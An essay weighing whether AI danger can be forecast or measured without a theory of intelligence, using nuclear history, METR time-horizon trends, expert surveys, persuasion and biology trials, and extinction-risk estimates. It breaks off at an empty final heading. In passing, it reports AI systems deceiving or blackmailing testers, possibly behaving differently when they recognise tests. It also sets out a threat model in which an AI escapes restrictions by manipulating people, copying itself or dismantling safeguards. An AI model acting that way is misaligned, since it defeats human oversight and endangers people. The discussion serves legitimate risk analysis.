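Shah and Bensinger disagreed most about whether general AI involves anything like new physics. Shah guessed that it does not, because he saw no reason to think the human brain differs in kind from the neural networks that recognise images. On that view, general AI would be present AI scaled up, and people should expect it to arrive fairly gradually. Bensinger did not think that AI needed mysterious new principles either. He relied on the example of humans, who learned to do particle physics and biochemistry although nothing in their evolutionary past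 had required it. He compared people who keep returning to the record of all technologies to a customer who worries that a bookshop won't have her book because most shops don't sell books.

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, traced the disagreement over whether AI will change suddenly or gradually to different views of human evolution. Those who expect a sudden change think that our ancestors' brains improved slowly until the core of general reasoning evolved. Those who expect gradual change think that brains only became good enough for people to accumulate culture, which produced the rest of our abilities. Both accounts are consistent with the fact that humans build spacecraft and chimpanzees do not.

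Richard Ngo, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that history could still show how rare great insights are, and whether people tend to overrate new inventions. Bensinger answered that neither fact would have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the force of an atomic bomb. He was right, but Ngo's suggestion is more useful for judging the other conclusion of the argument from missing theory, that general AI is far off. If great insights are rare and general AI needs one, it will probably take longer.

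Experience with an older technology can also be misleading. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, the American president's chief of staff, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. He was probably comparing it to chemical bombs.

Bensinger's question was serious in 1942 and left Robert Oppenheimer shaken, as Chibber (2015) reports in *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*. *Don't Fear the Strangelet* explains why no bomb has set fire to the air. Each joule that heats the fuel of a hydrogen bomb produces roughly a hundred joules through fusion, but the energy escapes too quickly to ignite the fuel around it. Designers can make a bigger bomb only by adding separate stages, each of which traps energy from the one before. Countries have now exploded more than 2,000 nuclear bombs without igniting the air, but this doesn't show that a starting estimate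 of 5% was right, since an event with a 50% chance also fails to happen half the time.

### How good is the figure of 5%?

A reader of the exchange tried to replace Shah's 5% with a count by looking at the history of 50 technologies, from aviation to roller coasters. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had plausibly had a big jump at some point. Shah thought this figure was reasonable for a field's whole history but gave several reasons for a much lower one for AI. For instance, researchers had been working on AI for some 60 years and might already have found the easy improvements, and the jump under discussion would have to come specifically at around human-level ability.

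The count also depended on how people measured progress. The transistor was one of the 12, but another reader pointed out that the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate when the key type of transistor appeared. The first atomic bombs were about as powerful per dollar as ordinary explosives, although uranium holds millions of times as much energy per kilogram. Energy per kilogram mattered more at Hiroshima, because it allowed one aircraft to destroy the city.

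### What the Sun could have shown

The comparison also depends on what a careful person could have inferred before anyone knew about radioactivity. A contributor to the forum LessWrong wrote an imaginary conversation between two late nineteenth-century researchers about the threat of "Uncontrollable Super-Powerful Explosives". The gradualist expects explosives to improve in small steps, as they had since gunpowder. The catastrophist argues that the Sun gives out so much energy that its source must be unlike any known fuel, and that if people ever learned to use that source, it would be a strange coincidence for their first bombs to be only about as strong as dynamite.

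The gradualist replies that the Sun may just be a very large ball of gas, heated as gravity pulls it together. The catastrophist answers that, according to the physicist Lord Kelvin, gravity could not have kept the Sun shining for as long as the Earth has existed. In modern figures, the Sun has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms and gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so the calculation is:

- If the Sun were made of coal, which releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram, it would have 6 × 10³⁷ joules to spend. It would burn out in about 5,000 years.
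- Contraction under gravity could supply about 4 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough for some 30 million years.
- The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so the Sun needs a source at least 150 times as large as gravity.

The gradualist accepts the logic but doubts Kelvin's calculation. The calculation was sound, but Kelvin and the catastrophist drew opposite conclusions from it. Kelvin was confident that gravity powered the Sun, so he argued that the Earth must be much younger than geologists believed. MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun* calls him "entirely wrong" but adds that he could not have found the correct theory before physicists discovered the structure of the atom. The catastrophist's argument therefore depended on trusting the geologists over the leading physicist of the day. Someone in 1870 could reasonably have trusted them, but could not have been sure they were right.

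Even a correct theory of the Sun's total energy would not have shown that anyone could release that energy in an instant. The Sun is bright because it is huge but, as one commenter pointed out, it produces very little power for its size. A kilogram of the Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts on average, while a kilogram of human body gives off more than 1 watt.

Some commenters thought the dialogue benefited from hindsight. The catastrophist sounds wise because readers know that nuclear weapons exist, but a similar character might have predicted jetpacks for everyone or routine travel to Mars. The author replied that readers should ignore how things turned out and ask which arguments made sense at the time. This is the right test, but readers can't entirely forget the outcome, and the author would probably not have chosen explosives as the example if nobody had ever built the bomb.

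The author also conceded that the case for a jump in AI has no equivalent of the catastrophist's best evidence, Kelvin's calculation that no ordinary fuel could account for the Sun. In the dialogue, the Sun stands for the human brain and ordinary explosives for present AI. Nobody has a similar calculation showing that a larger neural network could not do what a brain does, and Shah thinks it probably could.

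A reader of Bensinger's exchange with Shah raised a different objection, arguing that people in 1800 could have worked out more than Bensinger allowed. Volcanoes had erupted and meteors had struck without setting off a reaction that consumed the planet, so a bomb that did something wholly new would probably need unusual materials or conditions. That would make it expensive, and more likely to come from a large organisation than from a lone inventor. Another reader answered that everything people had observed by 1800 was consistent with any atomic bomb burning up the air.

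The reader who raised the objection seems right on the more general point that an example of past ignorance does not refute everyone who claims to know something now. This is a problem for Bensinger if he wants to show that nobody can say how gradual AI will be, and equally for sceptics who say that worrying about AI now is like worrying about atomic weapons in 1800. Both have to look at the evidence about AI itself.

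### Where the comparison fails

Physicists had three advantages that AI researchers lack. The first is that energy is conserved, so a bomb cannot release more than its fuel contains. Once physicists could estimate the energy in a gram of radium or uranium, they knew the most that a gram could do. AI has no such law, and nobody can use a system's computing power to calculate the greatest harm it could cause.

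Physicists could also measure energy from radium and coal in the same unit, so Frederick Soddy could compare atomic energy with dynamite long before anyone made an atomic weapon. AI test scores have no common unit. An increase from 50% to 60% in mathematics may be a bigger or smaller advance than the same increase in programming, and nobody can convert either into a number of lives at risk.

Finally, a chain reaction has a sharp threshold, the critical mass. General AI may have one threshold, several or none. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, so it had passed some of the thresholds that people might set but not others.

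AI researchers have some advantages that physicists lacked. They can test a weak AI system, then a stronger one, and look for early signs of trouble. Physicists could not build a series of small bombs and watch them get stronger, because anything less than a critical mass does not explode. AI researchers can also study humans, who are a working example of general intelligence, while nobody in 1933 had a working example of an atomic bomb. But humans are a better guide to what general AI could do than to what it would try to do, because human wishes come from a history of living in groups and raising children, which a machine doesn't share.

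The most important difference is that a bomb has no aims. Physicists never had to ask what uranium would try to do, and it behaved the same way whether or not they were measuring it. Some AI systems have deceived or blackmailed people in tests. UnHerd suggests that these systems may have recognised the tests and acted as they thought the situation called for, in which case the results could exaggerate the danger. But a system that recognised a test might instead behave better than usual, which would hide the danger. Unlike physicists working with uranium, though, AI developers can at least try to train their systems not to hurt people.

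People also built the atomic bomb to destroy things. Companies build AI to be useful, so a catastrophe would require either a mistake or a person who wanted one. This makes any particular system less likely to do harm than a bomb, but it also means that far more people want to build and use AI. Hatz lists related differences that critics have pointed out: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder for inspectors to detect than uranium. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be valuable, since people can learn from a nuclear policy even if they learn that it would not work for AI. That is a good reason to use nuclear history to think about policy, but it does not help anyone estimate how dangerous AI is.

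### Technologies that never arrived

People looking for a precedent for AI are likely to remember the atomic bomb, which is famous because it worked, and to forget inventions that experts promised or feared but nobody ever built. Self-replicating nanomachines are one example. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler warned of microscopic machines that could copy themselves using the materials around them. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. If they did not run out of materials, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

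Drexler's arithmetic was as sound as the physicists' calculations about neutrons. He also had an existence proof in living cells, which copy themselves. Some bacteria do it in about 20 minutes. But 40 years later, nobody has built the kind of self-replicating machine he described. In 2004 Drexler co-wrote a paper arguing that nanotechnology factories would not need machines that could replicate on their own.

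A fairer list of precedents would include cases like this one.

| Forecast or fear | Evidence at the time | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying machines heavier than air | Birds can fly | First flights in 1903 |
| Atomic explosives (Soddy, 1903) | Radium gives off heat | First bomb in 1945 |
| A bomb that ignites the air (1942) | It would be hotter than anything before it on Earth | Physicists ruled it out |
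| Controlled fusion within 20 years (the physicist Homi Bhabha, 1955) | The Sun and the hydrogen bomb run on fusion | No commercial power station |
| Self-replicating nanomachines (Drexler, 1986) | Living cells copy themselves | Nobody has built one |
| Strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert all matter they touch (1999) | Some theories allowed them | Particle colliders have done no such harm |

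Two of the six came true, or 33%. Counting only the dangers leaves out flying machines and fusion power, and gives one in four, or 25%. Counting only the inventions with an example in nature leaves out the burning air and the strangelets, and gives two in four, or 50%. The rate depends on which cases are counted, and adding jetpacks or telephones would change it again. None of these figures is the probability that general AI will arrive or that it will be dangerous.

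Some of the failures may also be temporary. In 1938, 35 years after Soddy's warning, a fair-minded historian would have listed atomic explosives among the things that had not happened. Fusion power and nanomachines could still arrive. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because nobody would be left to record a technology that had killed everyone. Any list of past dangers will therefore show that humanity survived them all, however risky they were.

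Other authors select cases on purpose. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes thirteen ways in which superintelligent AI could go wrong and matches each with similar past events. Nielsen mentions asbestos, leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT, whose inventors meant to help people and whose early critics got little attention. One such example can show that a kind of accident is possible. To show how likely it is, the authors would also have to count the times people took similar risks and nothing went wrong.

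Nuclear physics is only one of the comparisons a person could choose. Hatz notes that people have also compared AI to fire, climate change and the arrival of aliens, and Andrew Ng calls it the new electricity. Electricity is a much less frightening precedent, and someone who started from it would probably reach a calmer view without knowing any more about AI. Nobody can rerun nuclear history to find out which parts were luck, either.

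The atomic comparison is still a good answer to the claim that, without a theory of intelligence, there can be no grounds for concern. That claim is a general rule about what people can know, so a single counterexample, such as Soddy's warning, refutes it. But nobody can work out from the comparison how probable a catastrophe is. The UnHerd essay predicts that most likely "we don't all die", but the events of 1933 provide no basis for that prediction.

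## Can AI danger be forecast or measured without a theory of intelligence?

Judging the danger of AI involves forecasting when systems will gain new abilities, measuring the harm that present systems can do, and estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Premise (3), that people cannot judge the danger of what they do not understand, could be false for one of these tasks and true for another. Similarly, people may be able to forecast a volcano's eruption by measuring the gas it releases and how fast the ground is rising, even if nobody understands the volcano well enough to say how likely it is to destroy the nearest city.

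### Measuring AI in human hours

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

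METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then gives each model several attempts at the same tasks. It fits the results with a curve equivalent to

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

- p is the model's chance of completing a task.
- t is the time that the task takes a person.
- h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 1, so p is 50%.
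- b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task (odds of 4 to 1) and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task (odds of 1 to 4).

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its results varied more from task to task than the curve suggests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

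METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. The tasks soon became too easy for the best models, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results from a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

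If a working week is 40 hours and the trend continues, the horizon m months after November 2026 will be

40 × 2^(m/3.6) hours

At that rate, the horizon would reach about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, after a year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times the present horizon, so reaching it would take 5.6 doublings. The date it gets there depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon reaches a working year |
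|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | Average since 2019 | December 2029 |
| 4.3 months | Average since 2023 | November 2028 |
| 3.6 months | Latest estimate | July 2028 |
| 1.8 months | Twice the latest pace | September 2027 |

This calculation doesn't require a theory of intelligence, and similar ones have worked tolerably well. In January 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. It was about 12 hours by February and about 40 by November, which was higher than predicted but within the forecast's plausible range. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth of tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year.

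### What a longer horizon means

The horizon is harder to interpret than to extrapolate. People had been timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January set, and the other times were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that errors in the human times could make a model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift a forecast date by only about four months at the latest pace, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

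A bigger problem is that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. If so, people can predict when a model will reach a certain score, but they have no sound way to say that AI became twice as capable last year.

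Most of METR's original tasks also came with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result, and real work often lacks both. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. OpenAI's figures came from its *Research acceleration* report (2026). The extrapolation gave the best models in September a horizon of nearly 27 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam's figures for real work imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Even when he compared the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long.

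Some of this gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But METR found a similar weakness when it added open-ended work to its tests. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast based on time horizons is therefore much better evidence about when AI will write a large program unaided than about when it will run a laboratory.

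### A trend that changed speed

A trend line is reliable only while the process that produces it stays the same. Kepler's laws keep predicting the orbit of Mars because the planet has no effect on how gravity works. But AI models now help build their successors, so they can change the process that produces the trends in AI.

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much difference this makes, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

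The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests. If it had been rising by 10 points a year, a straight-line forecast made in October 2025 would have predicted another 10 points by October 2026, but METR's estimate implies a rise of about 19. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than twice as fast.

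The headline estimate is less reliable than it looks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that the published graph also fits another explanation, in which a new and larger family of models caused a single jump and progress afterwards was about 1.6 times as fast as before. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a single jump may not happen again.

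Few people had predicted the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team did not expect it, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Greenblatt had earlier been wrong in the opposite direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (Greenblatt, 2025), he recalled finding reasonably compelling arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. It was a little over two hours.

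Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation now puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human help, less than a year away. That is possible, but it assumes the faster trend will continue, and the same kind of assumption failed for the slower trend. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. To know whether the acceleration will continue, researchers would need to know how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next, which they have only begun to measure.

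### What experts expected

Surveys of researchers are another way to forecast without a theory. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, later than the median because some people gave dates centuries away.

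AI Impacts, a research group, later ran larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. It set a stricter condition, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Number of respondents | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
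| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The expected date barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years closer in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Small changes in wording made an even bigger difference. The 2023 survey asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2116, which was 69 years later than the median for tasks. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the gap suggests that many of the researchers did not have a settled view.

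Past forecasts of AI progress also give little reason for confidence. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The median respondent in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could. The same respondents did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until around 2060. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, but the score reached 50% in June 2022.

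Experts have been too optimistic about some AI abilities and, at the same time, too pessimistic about others, so nobody knows whether to move their present forecasts earlier or later. The surveys are still useful evidence against the claim that informed people agree that general AI is centuries away.

### Testing for harm directly

Measuring a present danger can be much simpler, because testers can look at the outcome. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford on how well AI changes people's minds. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The researchers needed only a fair comparison and a way to count the money, and did not have to know whether the AI understands anyone or how its network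 selects an argument.

Researchers used the same approach to test whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet with AI models or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

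This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.6 times (a considerable help).

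The result also went out of date quickly. It appeared in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. By November, the best models' time horizon on software tasks was about 17 times as long as that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released as the trial was finishing. This does not show that the newer models are better at teaching someone to handle cells, but nobody could rule that out from the old trial. Researchers have to repeat the experiment for new models because they lack a theory of how such abilities develop, which might let them apply the old result.

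Tests like these can also miss dangers because of the people and tasks they include. A trained biologist with bad intentions might get more from a model than a novice would, or less. A person who gives money after one conversation might resist a campaign that lasts a year. A trial can measure how much a model helps with a known task, but not how much it helps with a form of attack nobody has thought to test.

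Some assessments are meant to give a warning before the harm is possible. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because this could leave less time to deal with other dangers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed this threshold. The two groups differed on this even though they had access to much of the same evidence.

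### How likely is a catastrophe?

In a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered three possible bases for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and argued that nobody has a sound one.

- **Past cases:** An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year because many have burned down before. AI has never caused an extinction, and no class of past events is similar enough to stand in for one.
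- **Theory:** Astronomers can calculate the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth from what they know about orbits and craters. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how advanced AI would behave.
- **Judgement:** A forecaster can weigh everything and give a number, but Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Forecasters' records on earlier questions are little help in deciding whose estimates of very rare events to trust. Suppose two forecasters each consider 100 unrelated disasters, and one gives every disaster a 1% chance while the other gives it 0.1%. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 90% if the second is (0.999¹⁰⁰). So even if all 100 questions passed without a disaster, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1. Someone may have an excellent record on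 elections and wars and still be wrong about the chance of extinction by a factor of ten.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with an outstanding record gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. Müller and Bostrom's survey asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if machines reached human level. Participants in a conference on general AI gave an average probability of 24%, and the most cited AI researchers gave 8%. The conference participants may have been more worried to begin with, since they had chosen to study general AI, and Müller and Bostrom had organised the conference.

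One reply is to divide the question into parts that are easier to judge. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave probabilities to six steps, each assuming the earlier ones had happened: people could build AI able to plan and act strategically (65%), they would have strong incentives to do so (80%), it would be much harder to build safe AI of this kind than unsafe AI that was still attractive to use (40%), some systems would seek power in harmful ways (65%), humans would permanently lose control as a result (40%), and that would be a catastrophe (95%). Their product is about 5%.

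This is an improvement, because a critic can say which step is wrong. But Carlsmith still had to judge each step without a record of similar cases. If each of his figures were a fifth lower, the result would fall to 1.3%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such figures should not be mistaken for measurements, but their criticism applies just as much to very low figures. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million also lacks past cases, a theory and a tested record.

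### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Karl Popper gave a more general reason to distrust long-range forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could would already have it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. David Deutsch uses this argument to distinguish prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which means claiming to know things that depend on ideas nobody has had yet. He remarks that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power, so they had not judged it unlikely.

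Frederick Soddy conceived of atomic explosives only three years later, without knowing how anyone would make them. His case suggests that Popper's argument goes too far, because someone may have good grounds for expecting a proof next year even though nobody can write it out today. METR extrapolates its time horizon to predict how long a task AI will be able to complete, without predicting what developers will have to discover to get there.

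Popper's argument is stronger against probabilities of extinction, because they depend on what people discover in response to the danger. A forecaster who imagines much more capable AI but only today's safety methods will overestimate the risk if those methods improve a lot. But if discoveries can't be predicted, nobody can assume that the right ones will come in time. The argument therefore undermines Yann LeCun's forecast that people will keep control of superintelligent machines as much as it undermines the forecast that they will lose it.

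### Models too simple to show the risk

Even if experience can't supply a probability of human extinction from AI, mathematics might show whether an argument that it would happen is sound. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, investigated what such a test would require. They chose the hypothesis that virtually any goal would result in human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, and took no position on whether it is true. The argument for this hypothesis has four steps.

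1. People cannot specify perfectly what they value.
2. An AI with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Extreme disruption would kill people, who depend on their surroundings to live.
4. A powerful enough AI can get round restrictions, for example by manipulating people, copying itself, dismantling the restrictions or doing something its designers did not foresee.

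A model can test a step only if it includes what the step is about. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to an argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A diagram in which the Moon stands still can't test that argument. Similarly, a model in which the AI has two buttons marked "help" and "harm" can't test step 1, because the difficulty is in saying what counts as harm. A virtual conference centre can't test step 2 if nobody can take its furniture apart. The characters in the computer game The Sims react too rigidly for an AI to manipulate them as it might manipulate real people.

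To prove anything, experts must also work out the AI's best strategy in the model. They can do this for some versions of poker, but each feature that makes a model more relevant also makes it harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the process behind the risk, if it exists, "might be invisible to current scientific methods".

Physicists asking whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air had an easier task than AI forecasters do, because they could ignore almost everything except how quickly hot nitrogen gains and loses energy. Even so, wartime scientists made serious errors in other calculations. A model of AI that omits people and their institutions may omit what decides the outcome, so a simple model in which the AI proves harmless gives little reassurance.

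This is perhaps the best support for premise (3), but Kovarik and colleagues did not prove that a suitable model is impossible. They also say that researchers could run useful experiments in a model too complicated to solve. Their analysis concerns AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, but a much less powerful AI might cause a disaster.

### Danger without general intelligence

Andrew Critch and David Krueger made this last point in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), known as ARCHES. They were concerned with prepotent AI, their term for AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop once it was deployed. This definition doesn't require general intelligence. They suggested that any of three abilities might be enough: running industry and developing technology without human help, copying itself faster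 than people could respond, or persuading and organising people unusually well. People are also physically fragile, so a system that changed the air or the temperature too much could kill everyone even if it couldn't write a poem or hold a conversation.

A virus is hard to stop even though it has no intelligence. This shows that a catastrophe doesn't require general intelligence, but it doesn't show that any narrow AI system is likely to cause one.

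If Critch and Krueger are right, researchers can learn something about the danger without agreeing on what intelligence is. They can test whether a system copies itself onto other computers, how well it runs a factory, or how much money it persuades strangers to give. Hackenburg and colleagues have already tested part of the last of these. But organising millions of people who are trying to resist is much harder than persuading one person to donate, and nobody knows how to calculate a system's ability to do it from its success with donations.

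## Should poor understanding make us wait or act?

People who agree that nobody can calculate the dangers of general AI still give opposite advice. Some think we should wait until we know more because we can't judge the danger, while others think we should take care now because we can't show general AI to be safe. Neither conclusion follows from ignorance alone. A walker who doesn't know how likely a wild mushroom is to be poisonous should leave it alone if she has other food, but perhaps not if she is starving. Her decision depends on what she could gain or lose, and on whether she can find out more before she eats.

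### Uncertainty as a reason for calm

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued that the right response to AI was "radical agnosticism". He wrote that nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would lead to when they were new, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He called existential risk a "distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

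Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. They would have no idea what it would do, but they would not conclude that there was nothing to worry about. He also considers three ways to defend Cowen's argument.

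- **Past inventions:** None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has killed everyone, so AI probably won't. Alexander answers that one could instead count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor among our ancestors, which would suggest that AI almost certainly will. The fossil record is messier than that, since some of these species lived alongside each other for a very long time, but he is right that someone has to argue for one comparison over the other.
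- **Many possibilities:** If a hundred things could happen and extinction is only one of them, its chance is 1%. But the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium, and anyone can make the list longer. That would lower the calculated danger without changing anything about the ship.
- **No proof:** Nobody has proved that AI will kill us, so we should assume it won't. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it could.

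Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is no better. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. An astronomer who knew nothing about the aliens would then have to give a 50% chance each to their being scientists, missionaries and traders, which adds up to 150%. Alexander's estimate of a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction comes from having thought about the question a lot, not from this rule.

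He also does not address Cowen's best argument. Cowen asks whether anyone would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land, and answers that people cannot stay where they are. Cowen thinks a long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending, whatever anyone does about AI. AI might help with other existential risks, and if America waited, China might take the lead. Cowen also supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

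This is a better argument because it compares the dangers of building AI with the dangers of not building it. But Cowen cannot make that comparison and remain a radical agnostic. He expects the good effects of AI to "considerably outweigh the bad", which is the kind of long-range forecast he says nobody can make.

### How small a chance can we ignore?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a cautious rule: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors already follow this rule. They treat many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out not to have had one, because it would be much worse to send home someone who had.

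Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned the day before that the rubber seals might fail in the cold, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management had been aiming for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated it at about one in 100.

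Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. With 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in 10 million per flight. Even this standard may be too lax for a danger to everyone. At the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the expected number of deaths from a shuttle launch with seven people on board was 0.07. For a one in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected number is 800. Reducing it to 0.07 would require a chance of about one in 114 billion.

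Nobody could show that the risk from AI is that small, or even below one in 10 million. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the danger have a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to investigate it. This seems right, but someone could use the same rule to demand attention for any catastrophe they can imagine. Price would reply that many leading AI researchers take this one seriously, which isn't true of most imagined catastrophes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that AI could kill everyone, but *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of their book, also accepts that some deadly possibilities are too remote to be worth thinking about.

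The rule also doesn't specify what to do about a risk once people decide to take it seriously. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) describes how people discussing AI often go straight from saying the risk isn't zero to concluding that everyone should be cautious. That skips the question of whether any precaution available now would work.

### The case for waiting

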